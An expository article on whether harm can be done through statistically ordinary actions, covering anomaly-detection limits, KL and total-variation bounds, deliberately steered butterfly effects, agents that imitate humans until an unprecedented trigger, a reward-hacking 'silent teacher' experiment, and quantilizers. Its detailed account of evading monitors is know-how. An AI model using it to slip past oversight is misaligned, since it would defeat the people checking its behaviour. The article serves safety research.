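# Harm delivered through actions that look statistically ordinary

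## What it means for behaviour to look ordinary

Someone causes harm through statistically ordinary behaviour when they use only actions that are normal for the setting, both in kind and in frequency. This matters to anyone who relies on a monitor, a person or system that watches behaviour to catch harm. Banks, stock exchanges and computer-security teams all run monitors that look for unusual behaviour, such as a payment out of line with a customer's habits, a burst of trading or a login at three in the morning. Such monitors would miss a wrongdoer who never did anything unusual. People who oversee AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks step by step with little supervision) also have to decide what to look for.

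A wrongdoer who predicted the consequences of small choices well enough might be able to steer towards an extreme outcome using only actions that people take all the time. Some argue that this kind of harm is possible and that monitoring for unusual behaviour fails to stop it. Others argue that staying ordinary also limits the harm. The best-known formal version of this view is the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best fraction q of a normal range of actions. Still others argue that monitors should watch purposes, internal mechanisms and outcomes instead of looking for unusual actions. These views differ partly because "ordinary" covers several different properties.

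### How anomaly detection works

Anomaly detection is monitoring that raises an alarm when behaviour is improbable given what normally happens. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) notes that statisticians were studying outliers in the nineteenth century, and cites work by Edgeworth from 1887. The use of anomaly detection against deliberate wrongdoing developed alongside shared computers. In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published an intrusion-detection model based on the premise that break-ins and misuse show up as abnormal patterns in a computer's usage records. Her model did not depend on any particular machine or security hole, and many later systems adopted its outline.

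The method has three steps. The monitor collects records from a period when, as far as anyone knows, nothing was wrong, and estimates from them a base distribution: how often each behaviour occurs when nothing is wrong. It then gives every new event a score that rises as the event's probability under the base distribution falls. A natural choice is −log₂ P(x), where P(x) is the probability of event x. An event with a chance of one in a thousand scores about 10 bits on this scale, and an event with a chance of one in a million about 20. Finally the operator sets a threshold, and any score above it raises an alarm. (Working systems often use cruder scores, such as the distance from an average, but the logic is the same.)

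Anomaly detection is attractive because nobody has to know in advance what an attack will look like. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) contrasts it with signature detection, which compares activity with a list of known attacks and so has difficulty with new ones. Anomaly detection could catch novel attacks, as well as abuses of legitimate privileges that no written rule covers.

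Chandola and colleagues list several difficulties in defining normal behaviour: the border between normal and abnormal is rarely sharp, normal behaviour changes over time, and malicious people adapt so that their actions appear normal. An embezzler, for example, may well adjust the accounts. Engineers who use the same statistics to find faults in machines can ignore this last problem, because a worn bearing does not adjust its vibration to match a sound one.

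### Why thresholds leave room beneath them

Suppose a company's computers handle one million sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). On an average day, it flags 9 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about one in 1,100 alarms is real.

The monitor in this example is good by most standards, but harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a small error rate on harmless sessions produces far more false alarms than real ones. People tend to overlook the starting proportions when they judge a test, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson applied this to computer security with a similar calculation for a small installation that has a million log entries and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion leaving a trace in ten entries. Even a detector that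 missed nothing would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

These figures matter because people have to respond to the alarms. No experiments on the patience of security staff existed at the time, so Axelsson turned to research on operators in places like power stations and paper mills. It suggested that most people would have lost faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

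To reduce false alarms, the operator raises the threshold. For half the alarms to be real at the company with a million sessions, the false-positive rate has to fall from 1% to about 9 in a million, assuming the monitor still catches 9 harmful sessions out of 10. It probably won't, because some harmful sessions score no higher than some harmless ones, so a higher threshold lowers the detection rate too. A higher threshold also means that more behaviour falls below it. A pattern that appears innocently in one session out of 10,000 is rare by most people's standards, but it still appears 100 times a day. Flagging it would add 100 false alarms a day, so the monitor has to let it pass, even when someone is using it to cause harm.

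Axelsson compared these requirements with published tests and found that the anomaly detectors all had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Those tests date from the 1990s, and the assumed number of intrusions was a guess. Better detectors would improve the results, but harmless events would still greatly outnumber harmful ones. More importantly, as Axelsson concedes, the calculation treats each intrusion as a brief event. An intruder who spends weeks inside a system under a stolen identity leaves many more traces, and a monitor that combines them has more evidence than one that judges each trace separately.

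### Measuring the distance from normal

How much more depends on how far the intruder's behaviour is from the base distribution. Statisticians have two standard measures of this distance, and both often come up in arguments about what monitors can catch.

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. For distributions P and Q it has two equivalent formulas, which *Lecture Note on LCSSX's Lower Bounds for Non-Adaptive Distribution-free Property Testing* (2020) sets side by side:

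TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)| = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Total variation distance runs from 0, when two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no outcome in common. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) shows that for two coins it equals the difference in their chances of heads. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 55% of the time are therefore 0.05 apart.

The total variation distance between two distributions, TV(P, Q), limits how well any test can tell which of them a single sample came from. Such a test can make two kinds of mistake, a false alarm or a miss. Rigollet and Hütter's *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) proves, under the name of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, that the probabilities of the two mistakes always add up to at least 1 − TV(P, Q), which is the overlap between the distributions. A monitor's detection rate can therefore exceed its false-positive rate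 by at most TV(P, Q).

The 90% detection rate in the company example therefore looks optimistic, since it requires harmful and harmless sessions to be at least 0.89 apart. If they were only 0.05 apart, like the two coins, a monitor judging one session at a time with a 1% false-positive rate could catch at most 6% of the harmful ones. With a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, it could catch at most about 5%, or one harmful session every two days.

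Real anomaly detectors usually perform below the ceiling. The likelihood-ratio test reaches it by comparing how probable the sample is under each of the two distributions. Anomaly detectors can't run this test because they have only an estimate of the base distribution and no model of how the wrongdoer behaves.

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures evidence. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951, and one of its older names, according to the entry on *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, is "information for discrimination". If behaviour really comes from Q, the divergence is the average evidence that each observation gives against its having come from P:

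KL(Q‖P) = Σₓ Q(x) log(Q(x)/P(x))

The answer is in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural. One bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of Q. If Q is the 55% coin and P is the fair coin, each head gives log₂(0.55/0.5), or about 0.138 bits, of evidence for bias, and each tail gives about 0.152 bits of evidence for fairness. Heads come up slightly more often, so the two nearly cancel, and the average gain is 0.0072 bits a toss. An observer needs about 138 tosses to collect one bit.

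Pinsker's inequality uses KL divergence to bound total variation distance. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) gives it as TV(P, Q) ≤ √(½ KL(P‖Q)), with the divergence in nats. This is useful because KL divergence, unlike total variation distance, adds up over independent observations. A hundred tosses have exactly a hundred times the divergence of one toss, so a small divergence per step limits how visible a long series of steps can be. For the two coins, the bound implies that the total variation distance can't reach 0.9 in fewer than about 320 tosses.

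A rule of thumb gives a similar answer. *ℓp Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* (2014) explains that telling a fair coin from one with a bias of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses, because random variation hides the bias until then. If ε is 0.05, that is about 400 tosses. An observer who tosses the coin 400 times and declares it biased if more than 210 heads come up will be wrong about one time in six, whichever coin it is. By a formula in *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model* (2026), reducing the overlap between the two coins' distributions of results from a tenth to a hundredth takes only about twice as many observations.

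A monitor that must detect any departure of a given size from ordinary behaviour, whatever its form, needs more samples as the number of possible behaviours grows. Checking whether a die with k sides is fair takes a number of rolls that grows with √k for a fixed tolerance, by a known result that *ℓp Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* cites. The monitor needs more samples than this because it also has to learn from data what ordinary behaviour looks like. When the ordinary and observed distributions are both unknown, the number of samples grows at least as fast as k^(2/3), where k is the number of possible outcomes, as Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) recall in *Verification of Statistical Properties*. For a million possible behaviours, √k is 1,000 and k^(2/3) is 10,000. A monitor with a good guess about what to look for can manage with far fewer samples.

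Collecting data for longer therefore helps the monitor as long as there is some deviation to find, but not if the distance is exactly zero.

### Actions, sequences and effects

Zero distance from ordinary behaviour could refer to a single action, a whole sequence of actions, or their effects. Any of these can be ordinary when another is not.

Chandola and colleagues call a single item that stands out a "point anomaly", such as a card payment far above anything the customer has spent before. They say most research concerns this type. A "collective anomaly" is a group of items that is odd only as a group. Their example is an electrocardiogram in which the trace stays at a low value for too long. The low value occurs in every heartbeat, so only its persistence is abnormal.

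Scoring a sequence by its improbability can also miss an unusual pattern. Suppose a coin lands heads 20 times running. Each toss is ordinary, but most people would say the run is not. Under the base distribution of a fair coin, every sequence of 20 tosses has the same probability, about one in a million, so the score −log₂ P(x) is 20 bits for all of them. To flag the run of heads, the monitor has to check whether some feature of the sequence, such as the number of heads or the length of the longest run, is unusual. It can therefore miss a sequence that is unusual only in a feature the designers didn't think of.

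Behaviour has ordinary effects if the outcomes that follow it are distributed as they would be when nothing is wrong. An ordinary-looking sequence of actions can still have unusual effects if each action comes at the right moment, and the list of actions may not reveal this.

### Ordinary in itself and ordinary in context

Two traders work in a market where the price rises on half of all days and falls on the other half, in random order. Each day, a trader either buys in the morning and sells at the close, or stays out. The random trader tosses a coin each morning and buys on heads. The foresighted trader knows in advance which days the price will rise, and buys on exactly those days.

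A monitor that sees only the list of buying days cannot tell them apart. Each list contains about half of all days, in no discernible order. The total variation distance between the two ways of buying is zero, and it stays zero if the lists run for a century. The difference appears only when the monitor puts the purchases next to the prices:

| What happens on a given day | Random trader | Foresighted trader |
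|---|---|---|
| Buys, and the price rises | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Buys, and the price falls | 1/4 | 0 |
| Stays out, and the price rises | 1/4 | 0 |
| Stays out, and the price falls | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Both traders buy with probability 1/2, so their lists of trades look alike. Over the four combinations of trade and market move, however, the total variation distance between the traders is 1/2, and the KL divergence of the foresighted trader from the random one is one bit per day. After 20 days, a trader tossing a coin would have about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the market as well as the foresighted trader.

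The foresighted trader's behaviour is *ordinary in itself*: its frequencies match the base distribution when a monitor looks at it alone. Behaviour is *ordinary in context* when it also relates to the rest of the world as normal behaviour does, including to facts that the monitor cannot see. The random trader passes both tests and the foresighted trader only the weaker one. (The example does need the market to be patternless. If rises came in long runs, the foresighted purchases would come in runs too, and the list might look odd on its own.)

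Being ordinary in context is a much stronger condition than being ordinary in itself, and the difference matters for harm. Another result in *Lecture Note on LCSSX's Lower Bounds for Non-Adaptive Distribution-free Property Testing* is that the average of any quantity on a scale from 0 to 1 can differ between two distributions by at most their total variation distance. If harm, measured on that scale, depended only on which actions someone took and how often, then behaviour that was ordinary in itself would do no more harm, on average, than normal behaviour does. But the traders take the same actions equally often and end up with very different amounts of money. If the price moves by 1% each day, a year of about 250 trading days leaves the random trader roughly level, give or take 11%. The foresighted trader, with 125 winning days out of 125, has multiplied the money about three and a half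 times. Profit depends on the purchases and the prices together, so the guarantee applies only if the combination of the two stays close to normal.

Monitors can take some context into account. Chandola and colleagues define a "contextual anomaly" as something that is odd in one setting but unremarkable in another. In their example, a shopper usually spends $100 a week but $1,000 in the week of Christmas, so spending $1,000 in a week in July is odd even though the shopper has spent that much before. Systems that look for insider trading likewise combine trading records with news, and a monitor with price data would soon catch the foresighted trader. These methods work only if the data include the relevant context, and someone has to decide in advance what counts as context.

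Imperfect foresight is harder to detect. Suppose a trader's choice to buy or stay out is right on 55% of days. The list of buying days still looks like coin tosses. When it is checked against prices, the record of right and wrong calls behaves like tosses of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, and each day supplies 0.0072 bits of evidence. At that rate, it would take about 2,800 trading days on average, or eleven years, to gather as much evidence as the trader with perfect foresight supplied in 20 days. The gain is also smaller, at about 12.5% in a year, against swings of 11% from luck alone. Beginning with Albert Kyle's 1985 trading model, part of market theory studies informed traders whose orders mix with those of people trading for unrelated reasons.

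Prices are public by the evening, so a monitor can compare them with the list of actions. A choice is harder to monitor when it depends on something nobody wrote down, such as a private conversation or a guess about how a particular colleague will react to an email. The monitor then has no record to compare with the actions and has to wait for their effects.

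## The case that ordinary-looking choices can reach extreme outcomes

Small choices sometimes have very large effects, even when the choices look ordinary. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the example of an AI system that makes breakfast on the day of a very close election. It serves apricots instead of biscuits to a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because of the meal, and Alice wins as a result. A monitor that judged breakfasts would not flag this one. A monitor that did would raise many false alarms, because cooks serve apricots every day and the choice almost never decides an election.

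Armstrong and Levinstein tried to define a "low impact" AI system in a way that would still allow a breakfast that happened to swing a very close election. They argue that all sorts of minor events could swing an election that close, so they look for ways to count only the changes that someone could predict in advance from knowing that the system was on. A footnote adds that the system's own difficulty in predicting helps separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones.

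That excuse works only if the cook doesn't know how the voter will react. A cook who knows can use the fruit to pick the winner, and the breakfast looks the same either way. The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan, who later discussed the example, doubted that it was harmless. He argued that even if minor events could swing one election, a system free to settle many close calls could put a lot of pressure on important features of the world.

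### Causing butterfly effects on purpose

The butterfly effect is the tendency of tiny changes in some systems, such as the weather, to grow into large ones. It is a problem for anyone who wants an AI system to leave the world mostly unchanged, because every action has such effects. In a 2019 online discussion, *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Filan pointed out that a running computer gives off heat, which moves the air and so changes later weather. People then do things at different times, meet different people and have different children.

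People cope with butterfly effects by holding one another responsible only for what is easy to predict. Victoria Krakovna, another AI safety researcher, argued that making the same allowance for an AI system might give it a reason to cause butterfly effects deliberately. The allowance is reasonable for people because they can't aim such effects, but a system that predicted well enough could. The easiest remedy she could see was to restrict the system's ability to model the consequences of its actions, which would also make it less useful.

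Arbital's *Low impact*, an article from an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, illustrates the temptation with the weather. If any action will move the atoms in the atmosphere, "you might as well have them end up somewhere you want". One possible fix is to count only the effects the system can foresee, but the article objects that this seems to permit releasing poison as long as the poisoner doesn't know who will get hurt.

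Filan turned the weather example into a test case called Chaotic Hurricanes. An AI system has to cool a data centre, and anything it does will disturb the atmosphere enough to create some hurricanes and prevent others, leaving the total roughly unchanged. It can do nothing, it can cool the data centre normally, in which case the hurricanes hit empty land of little value, or it can send hurricanes over the industrial nations to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions, which makes the data centre easier to cool.

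The number of hurricanes is the same whichever option the system chooses. Someone could see the difference only by comparing where the storms hit with a map of the world's industry, and by then the damage would be done. In the terms introduced earlier, the storms are ordinary in themselves but not in context.

The case is weak evidence, though, because Filan simply stipulates that the system can predict and steer hurricanes. In *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, Huang, Liu and Lall (2026) tried something similar with the aim of averting disasters. They used Aurora, a deep-learning weather model, to simulate Hurricane Sandy, which struck the United States in 2012. Warming and moistening the air at a few sensitive spots seven days before landfall moved the simulated track by about 322 km. However, the changes in their experiments warmed the air by roughly 7 to 10°C, which would stand out in any weather record.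 The result suggests that local changes can move a storm a long way, but it doesn't show that those changes could pass for ordinary weather.

### Twenty free choices

Everyday decisions are enough to make the argument. Suppose someone makes 20 small decisions in a week, each between two options that people choose equally often, such as answering a message before or after lunch. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, and all are equally likely, as with 20 tosses of a fair coin.

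If this person had perfect foresight and wanted to do harm, they would look ahead along all the paths and take the one with the worst ending. The week's circumstances determine which path that is. If those circumstances are unrelated to patterns of early and late replies, the worst path is equally likely to be any of the million. The person's choices are then ordinary in themselves, like the foresighted trader's list of buying days.

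The person can now bring about events that would otherwise be very rare. The estimates here treat the ending of each path as an independent draw from everything that might happen in such a week. A disaster with a one-in-100,000 chance in a random week then lies at the end of about ten of the million paths, and the chance that no path leads to it is less than one in 30,000. If the disaster has a one-in-a-million chance, there is a path to it in about 65% of weeks, and if it has a one-in-ten-million chance, in about 10%. Ten more decisions would multiply the number of paths by about a thousand.

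This calculation overstates what a wrongdoer can achieve. Two weeks that differ by one late reply usually end in much the same way, so a million paths may lead to only a handful of different endings, none of them disastrous. The argument is strongest where a small change can have a large effect, as in a tied election or a bank whose depositors are already nervous.

The danger also depends on how much worse the worst outcomes are than typical ones. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the worst of a million is about 4.9 standard deviations from the average. For the heights of adult men, that is roughly the difference between 1.75 m and 2.10 m, which is remarkable but not catastrophic. Doubling the number of decisions to 40 gives about a trillion paths, but the worst is still only about 7.1 standard deviations from the average. Selection is much more dangerous where the worst outcomes are thousands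 of times worse than typical ones, as with epidemics and wars.

The extreme outcome also depends heavily on perfect foresight. In a simpler case, each decision adds one point of harm if the person picks the harmful option and removes one if they don't. After 20 decisions, someone choosing at random ends up around zero, give or take 4.5 points, while someone with perfect foresight scores 20. Someone who can identify the harmful option only 55% of the time averages 2 points, which is well within the range of ordinary luck. They would need about 2,000 decisions to get as far beyond chance as the perfect predictor gets in 20.

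However, the person can choose each action in light of what has happened so far instead of planning the whole week on Monday, so short-range predictions may be enough. The more harmful choice does have to keep switching between replying late and replying early. If late replies always did more harm, the person would send mostly late replies, and a monitor that counted them could detect the pattern.

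Judging parts separately can hide a large effect even when nobody is selecting among random-looking options. *High impact from low impact* (Armstrong, 2015) gives a benign example. Two AI systems each supply one coordinate for a laser aimed at an asteroid. Each has instructions to assume that the other's signal won't get through, which would make the laser miss regardless of the coordinate it supplies. Each system can therefore treat giving the correct coordinate as low impact. But both signals get through, and the laser destroys the asteroid.

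### When the standard of normal is a learned model

The argument so far has assumed that the base distribution is known exactly. In practice, it has to be learned from records, and an agent that pursues a goal hard enough can exploit errors in the learned version. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of this kind for AI systems and demonstrates part of the mechanism in an experiment.

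The "RL" in the title stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results. Designers rarely manage to reward exactly what they want, so a system that is very good at earning reward may earn it in a way they would hate. A common precaution is to keep the system close to a trusted policy, a way of acting that the designers consider safe, such as that of careful humans. Nobody can write down the probability of every human action, so developers train a model to imitate humans and limit the system's KL divergence from that imitator. For a language model, the imitator is the version that has only learned to predict text.

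KL divergence measures evidence, so the limit caps how strongly, on average, the agent's actions can indicate that they came from the agent rather than the imitator. Cohen and colleagues add up this evidence over the agent's whole future and take the worst case over everything the agent might observe. With a limit of 10 nats, the actions would typically raise the odds that they came from the agent by a factor of no more than about 22,000 (e¹⁰).

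A limit of this kind does count the selection in the 20 decisions above. Each fully steered decision adds one bit, or 0.69 nats, as each day did for the foresighted trader, so all 20 come to about 14 nats. A monitor that has only one week of decisions can't measure this, because the measurement depends on what else the person might have done in the same circumstances. Even where designers can measure it, a limit of 20 nats allows 28 steered decisions.

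Cohen and colleagues point out that the limit keeps an agent close to the imitator, but not necessarily to the humans being imitated. Suppose careful humans never press a certain button, but an imitator, which can't be sure of this, assigns a 0.5% probability to pressing it. An agent then copies the imitator exactly. The humans' divergence from the imitator is only 0.005 nats, and the agent's divergence from the imitator is zero. But the agent's divergence from the humans is infinite, because a single press would prove that the actor wasn't a careful human.

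Training an imitator on records of what humans did penalises it heavily for treating those actions as unlikely, but very little for assigning a small probability to actions that humans never take. The imitator therefore tends to leave some probability on such actions, and an agent looking for reward can seek them out.

### Why more training data hardly helps

The paper's first theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every possible predictive program. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The imitator then shifts weight towards programs that predicted the past well. No real computer could carry this out, but researchers use it as a model of careful, open-minded reasoning.

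The theorem applies when something happens for the first time, such as an event E that has no precedent in the imitator's history. At that moment there is a policy that earns as close to the maximum reward as one likes and whose divergence from the imitator, in bits, is at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes a given object, U is the rule for scoring outcomes, and E is the unprecedented event. The third term covers the threshold at which the program stops searching for a better policy. This threshold is the target reward v multiplied by ξ, the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far. The constant d is the length of some general-purpose code for searching through plans.

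The proof constructs a modified copy of every program in the imitator's mixture. The copy makes the same predictions as the original until E happens, then predicts that the "human" will pursue maximum reward. This change adds at most Δ bits, so the copy's starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. Since E has never happened, both programs have made the same predictions so far, and the ratio of their weights has not changed.

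When E happens, doubles therefore hold at least a 2^−Δ share of the imitator's total weight. If the agent then switches to maximizing reward, the imitator assigns any sequence of actions the agent takes at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the agent assigns it, so an observer comparing the two can never gain more than Δ bits of evidence for the agent over the imitator, even if the agent continues for years.

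Suppose someone has worked beside a colleague for ten years. They have excellent evidence of how the colleague behaves on normal days, but no direct evidence against the theory that the colleague will behave normally until the first power cut on a Tuesday and steal the company's money from then on. Most people would dismiss this theory as absurd. The ideal imitator can only reduce the theory's weight according to its length, and the theory is fairly short.

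More records of human behaviour would rule out some triggers by giving more kinds of event a precedent, but simple new events would keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. One reason is that the clock reaching a certain time is itself a new event, and some very large numbers, such as 10^100, have very short descriptions. A patient agent could imitate humans faithfully until one of these events occurred, using none of its allowance.

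This becomes dangerous if an agent can permanently earn near-maximum reward only by doing something terrible, such as taking control of the reward away from the humans who set it. Cohen and colleagues consider that fairly plausible for a sufficiently capable agent. In that case, a KL limit protects people only if it is tighter than Δ, no matter how good the imitated humans were.

A second theorem shows that limiting total variation distance instead would be worse, since this fails even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted one. Under such a limit, only the actions that are best for earning reward become more likely. For example, a limit of 0.01 lets the agent move 1% of the probability from any actions to any others. The agent can behave perfectly 99% of the time and use the remaining 1% for the plan with the highest reward, even if no careful human would ever consider that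 plan. A limit on KL divergence from the trusted policy would rule this out, because the divergence is infinite if the agent gives any probability to an action the trusted policy never takes.

The earlier result about average harm still holds. If harm is measured from 0 to 1, a total variation distance of 0.01 can raise average harm by at most 0.01. But if 1 is a catastrophe, that increase may mean a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe.

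### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real model behaves at all like the ideal imitator. They used Mixtral, an openly available language model that was close to the state of the art in prediction at the time. In a simulated conversation, an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote a teacher's lines, and Mixtral wrote a student's. A separate program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward.

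A fixed KL budget limited how far the agent could diverge from Mixtral's own way of writing the teacher over the whole conversation, which lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of those four because it had not learned to earn much reward.

The agents drifted towards saying nothing, though one might have expected a friendly, encouraging teacher. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which scores 0.5. Empty replies are also very short, so the agents could fit many more of them into 256 tokens. When allowed 20 nats, the agents changed the transcript from double to single spacing to make room for more.

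The agents used most of their budget in the first few exchanges, when a silent teacher was still surprising. Once a conversation contained several empty lines, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing the pattern used almost none of the budget. The theorem's imaginary agent likewise draws on its budget once to switch to a simple pattern, which it can then continue indefinitely.

A budget of 20 nats averages less than 0.08 nats per token over the conversation. Doubling the conversation to 512 tokens without increasing the total budget halved that average, but the agents didn't behave more normally. Empty replies remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A monitor that measured only the average divergence per step would have wrongly indicated that behavior was closer to normal in the longer conversation.

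The researchers then had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the less optimised version.

| Question | Mixtral preferred to the 20-nat agent | Mixtral preferred to the 10-nat agent | 10-nat agent preferred to the 20-nat agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which teacher is better? | 88.7% | 84.7% | 82.3% |
| Which is more complex or unpredictable? | 96.0% | 71.0% | 85.7% |

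The margins of error are about 2 to 5 percentage points, so the pattern is clear. GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak judge by present standards, but identifying a teacher who won't speak as a bad teacher hardly requires a strong one.

Cohen and colleagues also argue that the agents had moved further from human behaviour than the budget suggests. In one transcript the student says, "I didn't want to bother you", and the teacher repeatedly gives no answer. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher like that. The agent was therefore probably more than 10 nats from the human writing Mixtral had learned from, even though it stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral itself.

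### How much the result supports

The experiment supports the claim that an imitator can assign too much probability to simple behaviour that humans would rarely or never show. It doesn't test the whole theorem, which requires near-optimal policies in general to be simple because they earn a lot of reward. Silence is simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they name the reliance on Solomonoff induction as the main limitation of their negative results. The theorem also gives no figure for Δ. Code for searching through plans could easily run to hundreds of bits, and a limit of 10 or 20 nats (14 or 29 bits) might then be tight enough to stop the policy that the proof describes.

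A more basic objection is that the silent teacher's behaviour was plainly strange to a human reader, even though it had a low KL divergence from Mixtral's. One commenter on the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suspected that odd behaviour with a low KL divergence would often still look odd in a high-level summary. The commenter suggested checking behaviour at several scales, from single tokens to summaries of the whole, but noted that someone would need to test the idea.

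The paper therefore gives less support to the idea of an invisible catastrophe than its title might suggest. The cook's behaviour with the apricots is normal by both human and model standards, while the silent teacher's is nearly normal only by the model's. Cohen and colleagues have found a flaw in learned baselines, which matters for monitoring because anomaly detectors also learn their base distribution from records. If a detector assigns too much probability to simple behaviour in new situations, it may fail to flag behaviour that would alarm a person.

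Work on training language models since the paper's conference version appeared in July 2025 suggests that a KL limit is a rough safeguard in other ways too. According to *ARMOR* (2026), standard practice in reinforcement learning now uses only minimal KL penalties. In its experiments on a mathematics model, penalising divergence from the best version so far was not enough to both stabilise training and let the model keep improving. A very strong penalty discouraged all changes, including useful ones.

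A large divergence isn't necessarily bad, either. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model, the program that scores a system's answers during training, adjusted to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. In experiments, a system trained on those scores did better without a KL penalty than with one, and ended up good at its task and far from its starting point. With an ordinary reward model, removing the penalty made the system much worse. One therefore can't tell much about harm from how far behaviour has moved from a learned baseline without also knowing what the system was pursuing.

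Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator as a remedy. It would give each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of human behaviour that remains plausible. When the models assign different probabilities, these minimums add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help. With high probability, an agent within a given KL limit of this imitator is also within that limit of the humans. When the paper was written, nobody knew how to build a practical version, and the agent would sometimes have to ask for help instead of acting.

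Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, address the same weakness through the agent's beliefs about reward. Their agent believes that a very large penalty is possible, although the true rewards only run from 0 to 1. Once it is used to high rewards, it has a lot to lose from untried schemes, and it hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected reward falls below a threshold. They prove that the agent will not trigger any event that a sufficiently short program can recognise unless a mentor has triggered it before. In theory, this closes the loophole for simple unprecedented events, but the guarantee does not cover a disaster that only a long program could recognise.

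Neither remedy would stop the cook. If careful humans serve apricots half the time, always serving them to one voter on one morning diverges by 0.69 nats from even a perfect model of careful humans. A limit low enough to forbid that would also forbid almost every other definite decision.

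## The case that staying ordinary limits the harm

According to the argument that staying ordinary limits harm, an agent that never makes any action much more likely than normal cannot make the consequences of its actions much more likely either. For example, the cook who always serves apricots to one voter is only twice as likely to serve that breakfast as a careful human would be, so anything that follows from the breakfast, including Alice's victory, becomes at most twice as likely.

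### Choosing at random from the best few

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, turned this idea into a design in 2015. She wanted an alternative to maximizers, agents that always take the action with the highest expected score. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced her work, gives the example of a maximizer that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

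Taylor's quantilizer uses a base distribution of actions (for example, actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them), a score for ranking them, and a fraction q. It keeps the top-scoring fraction q of the distribution and picks an action from it at random, in proportion to the base probabilities. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions that have some chance of occurring under the base distribution.

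Suppose one in a million of the investment plans a human might try would crash the market, and these are the most profitable plans. A maximizer picks one of them every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 discards the least profitable 90% of plans and picks at random from the rest, so its chance of crashing the market is one in 100,000.

The general bound takes two steps to prove. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions that survive the cut have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to bring the total back to 1. Discarded actions get zero, and an action on the borderline gets whatever is left over, which is never more than D(a)/q. For every action, then,

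Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, where c(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σₐ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ D(a)c(a)

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution. If a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution, its chance under a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is at most one in 10,000. It reaches that limit only if all the catastrophic actions rank in the top 1%.

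The method works even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The apple taken is very likely to be safe.

The limit on harm depends on the agent choosing its action at random. In *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (2023), Alex Altair asked why an agent shouldn't take the action at the 99th percentile. That would make an action with a tiny base probability certain, and its hidden harm might be enormous. Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that agents have the same problem if they pick the single action with the best weighted sum of score and normality. Where actions vary continuously, each exact action has a base probability of zero, so the possible harm has no limit. According to MIRI,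 Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that keep the harm this low.

An agent that needs only a good enough score might get it by building a maximizer. A quantilizer would do this at most 1/q times as often as an agent sampling from the base distribution. However, *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep the quantilizing rule when it improves itself or builds other agents. The bound therefore helps only if building maximizers is rare among the people the agent copies, which may not be true of AI developers.

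### From one decision to a thousand

An agent makes many decisions. If each carries the maximum risk of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 separate decisions is about 10%. For someone following the base distribution, it would be about 0.1%. The quantilizer is still roughly 100 times as dangerous, as the bound allows, but that increase matters much more once the normal risk has built up over many decisions.

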